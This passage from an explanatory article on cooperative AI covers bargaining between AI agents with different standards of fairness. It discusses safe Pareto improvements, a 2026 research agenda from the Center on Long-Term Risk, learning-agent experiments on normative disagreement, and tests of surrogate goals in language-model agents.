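But player 2 no longer penalizes player 1 for claiming more. If player 1 claims (8, 4) instead of (6.67, 6.67), the initial result is (3.63, 3.13), which the guarantee raises to (5, 3.13). Player 1 gets 5 with either claim, while the higher claim cuts player 2's payoff in half. This is the pirate problem again. If player 1 also thinks there is a small chance that player 2 will accept anything, it has a positive reason to raise its claim. Player 1 still penalizes player 2, who gets 6.18 by holding to Nash's point and 6.67 by agreeing to the other point.

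DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiating many times, with each round required to improve on the last, can't guarantee the players much more. Suppose each player believes that the other will probably concede almost everything in the last round. Each then makes only tiny offers until the end, and both finish barely above the guarantee. With such beliefs and a bad enough starting point, the farmers could end up close to (5, 0).

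### Claims that anticipate the repair

The Center on Long-Term Risk, the London research group where DiGiovanni and his coauthors wrote their paper, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026. The agenda takes it as settled that if all agents adopt the same safe Pareto improvement, each does at least as well as under their original strategies, even if they disagree about what is fair. It is less clear when each agent will want to adopt one.

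An agent might fear that the others will bargain harder if it takes part, or that they will insist on a different improvement. The theorem of DiGiovanni and colleagues removes both fears, but the Center wants to relax its assumptions. For example, the theorem assumes that players commit simultaneously, though unpublished work suggests the main argument doesn't need this. It also requires each player to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Its assumptions about beliefs might fail if an opponent sets its demands by a crude signal, such as whether an agent uses safe Pareto improvements at all.

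The agenda also describes a flaw in the published algorithm, which the Center credits Lukas Finnveden with identifying. A program makes its extra offers to any program that renegotiates, however aggressively, so the other side has little to lose by pushing harder. The Center proposes making the offers conditional on the other side's behaviour. It expects this to work but has not yet confirmed it formally.

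A harder question is how the original demands should be set. The Center compares the problem to moral hazard, where people take more risks because they are insured. An agent that expects a safe Pareto improvement to soften any conflict may demand more from the start, and if others anticipate this, they may refuse to take part. The agenda considers two conditions that might reassure them:

- **Participation independence:** the agent demands the same amount whether or not the other side takes part.
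- **Foreknowledge independence:** the agent demands the same amount as it would have if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part.

Participation independence is the promise that Friendly could make to Clippy in DiGiovanni's earlier example. But an agent can keep this promise and still be influenced by the prospect of a repair. Suppose player 1 claims (8, 4) from everyone because it expects most opponents to renegotiate, and would have claimed only (6.67, 6.67) from an opponent it knew wouldn't. Player 1 keeps the promise, since its demand doesn't depend on whether player 2 renegotiates. However, if player 2 doesn't renegotiate, the players get (3.63, 3.13) instead of (4.24, 6.18), so the prospect of a repair has made both worse off.

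The Center doesn't yet know whether agents need the stronger condition. If they do, the order of decisions matters. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before setting its demands still has something to lose from a threat. If Bob sets his demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later protect him, he has a reason to set them too high.

### Experiments with learning agents

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tests what happens when agents learn different standards of fairness separately and then have to cooperate. It uses games with one obvious way to cooperate (the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a similar game about collecting coins) and games with several ways that favour different players.

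The simplest of these is a repeated choice between Bach and Stravinsky. The players get (4, 1) if both choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Three outcomes each have a reasonable principle behind them. Bach gives the highest total, Stravinsky gives the most to whoever gets less, and a fair coin toss between the two, which gives (3, 1.5) on average, has the highest product of payoffs.

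Some of the agents used a version of tit-for-tat, learning one policy that maximised a given measure of welfare and another that punished a partner for departing from it. Agents trained separately usually cooperated when there was one obvious way to do so. In games with several ways to cooperate, they did slightly worse if they had learned the same measure of welfare and much worse if they had learned different ones.

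The clearest figures come from a second coin game, in which two players move around a grid. They can collect some coins only together, which benefits one player more, and each can collect certain other coins alone. Always collecting the shared coins gives the highest total, but an agent that dislikes inequality wants the disadvantaged player to sometimes take a coin of its own. Stastny and colleagues scored the results from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best possible result by either standard. Two agents that maximised the total scored 0.82. One such agent paired with an agent that disliked inequality scored 0.12, partly because the agents mistook a different idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

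The researchers then gave some agents a list of standards. When one of these agents noticed its partner following a different standard, it chose again at random from its list, and it punished only what it recognised as defection. An agent that maximised the total scored 0.69 with a partner that could follow either standard. In the Bach and Stravinsky game, cooperation failed only when the two agents' lists shared no standard.

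These lists work like fair sets without a penalty slope and share their weakness. A flexible agent follows whatever standard a stubborn partner insists on, so the partner loses nothing by being stubborn. Stastny and colleagues call this a tradeoff between robust cooperation and exploitability. They also show that if two standards are both equilibria and each player insists on the one it prefers, neither can get more than the other's standard would give it. For the farmers, that limit is (5, 6.67), the same as Armstrong's outcome.

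The experiments show that this kind of failure can happen, but not how common it is. The researchers wrote the lists and the switching rule by hand, and chose the training settings that worked best for agents trained together. In the Bach and Stravinsky game, they also discarded agents that were supposed to maximise the total but learned the equal outcome instead.

Later work has moved to language models. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) presents a test for them based on the board game Diplomacy. On a small version of the board, two players border the same neutral province, and everyone can disarm once one of them has taken it. Both ways of assigning the province are Pareto optimal equilibria, but the two players prefer different ones. The proof covers only this small board, but it is some evidence that the full game also has bargaining problems. If so, the game is suitable for testing whether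 models can agree on an equilibrium.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can treat a threat to burn money like an equally costly ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios and compared four methods. Instructing the model worked much less well than training it on examples or splitting the task into three steps: detecting the threat to burn money, translating it into an ordinary threat, and responding to the translation in a fresh context. Training and the three-step method matched the model's usual responses about equally well, but the three-step method had fewer side effects on other tasks. It leaves the model's behaviour unchanged whenever the first step finds no threat to burn money.

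These tests cover only how an agent responds to a threat, so they don't show whether two agents with different fair points would agree to such an arrangement. The Center plans to test whether current models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. In its informal experience, the models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even with plenty of background material.
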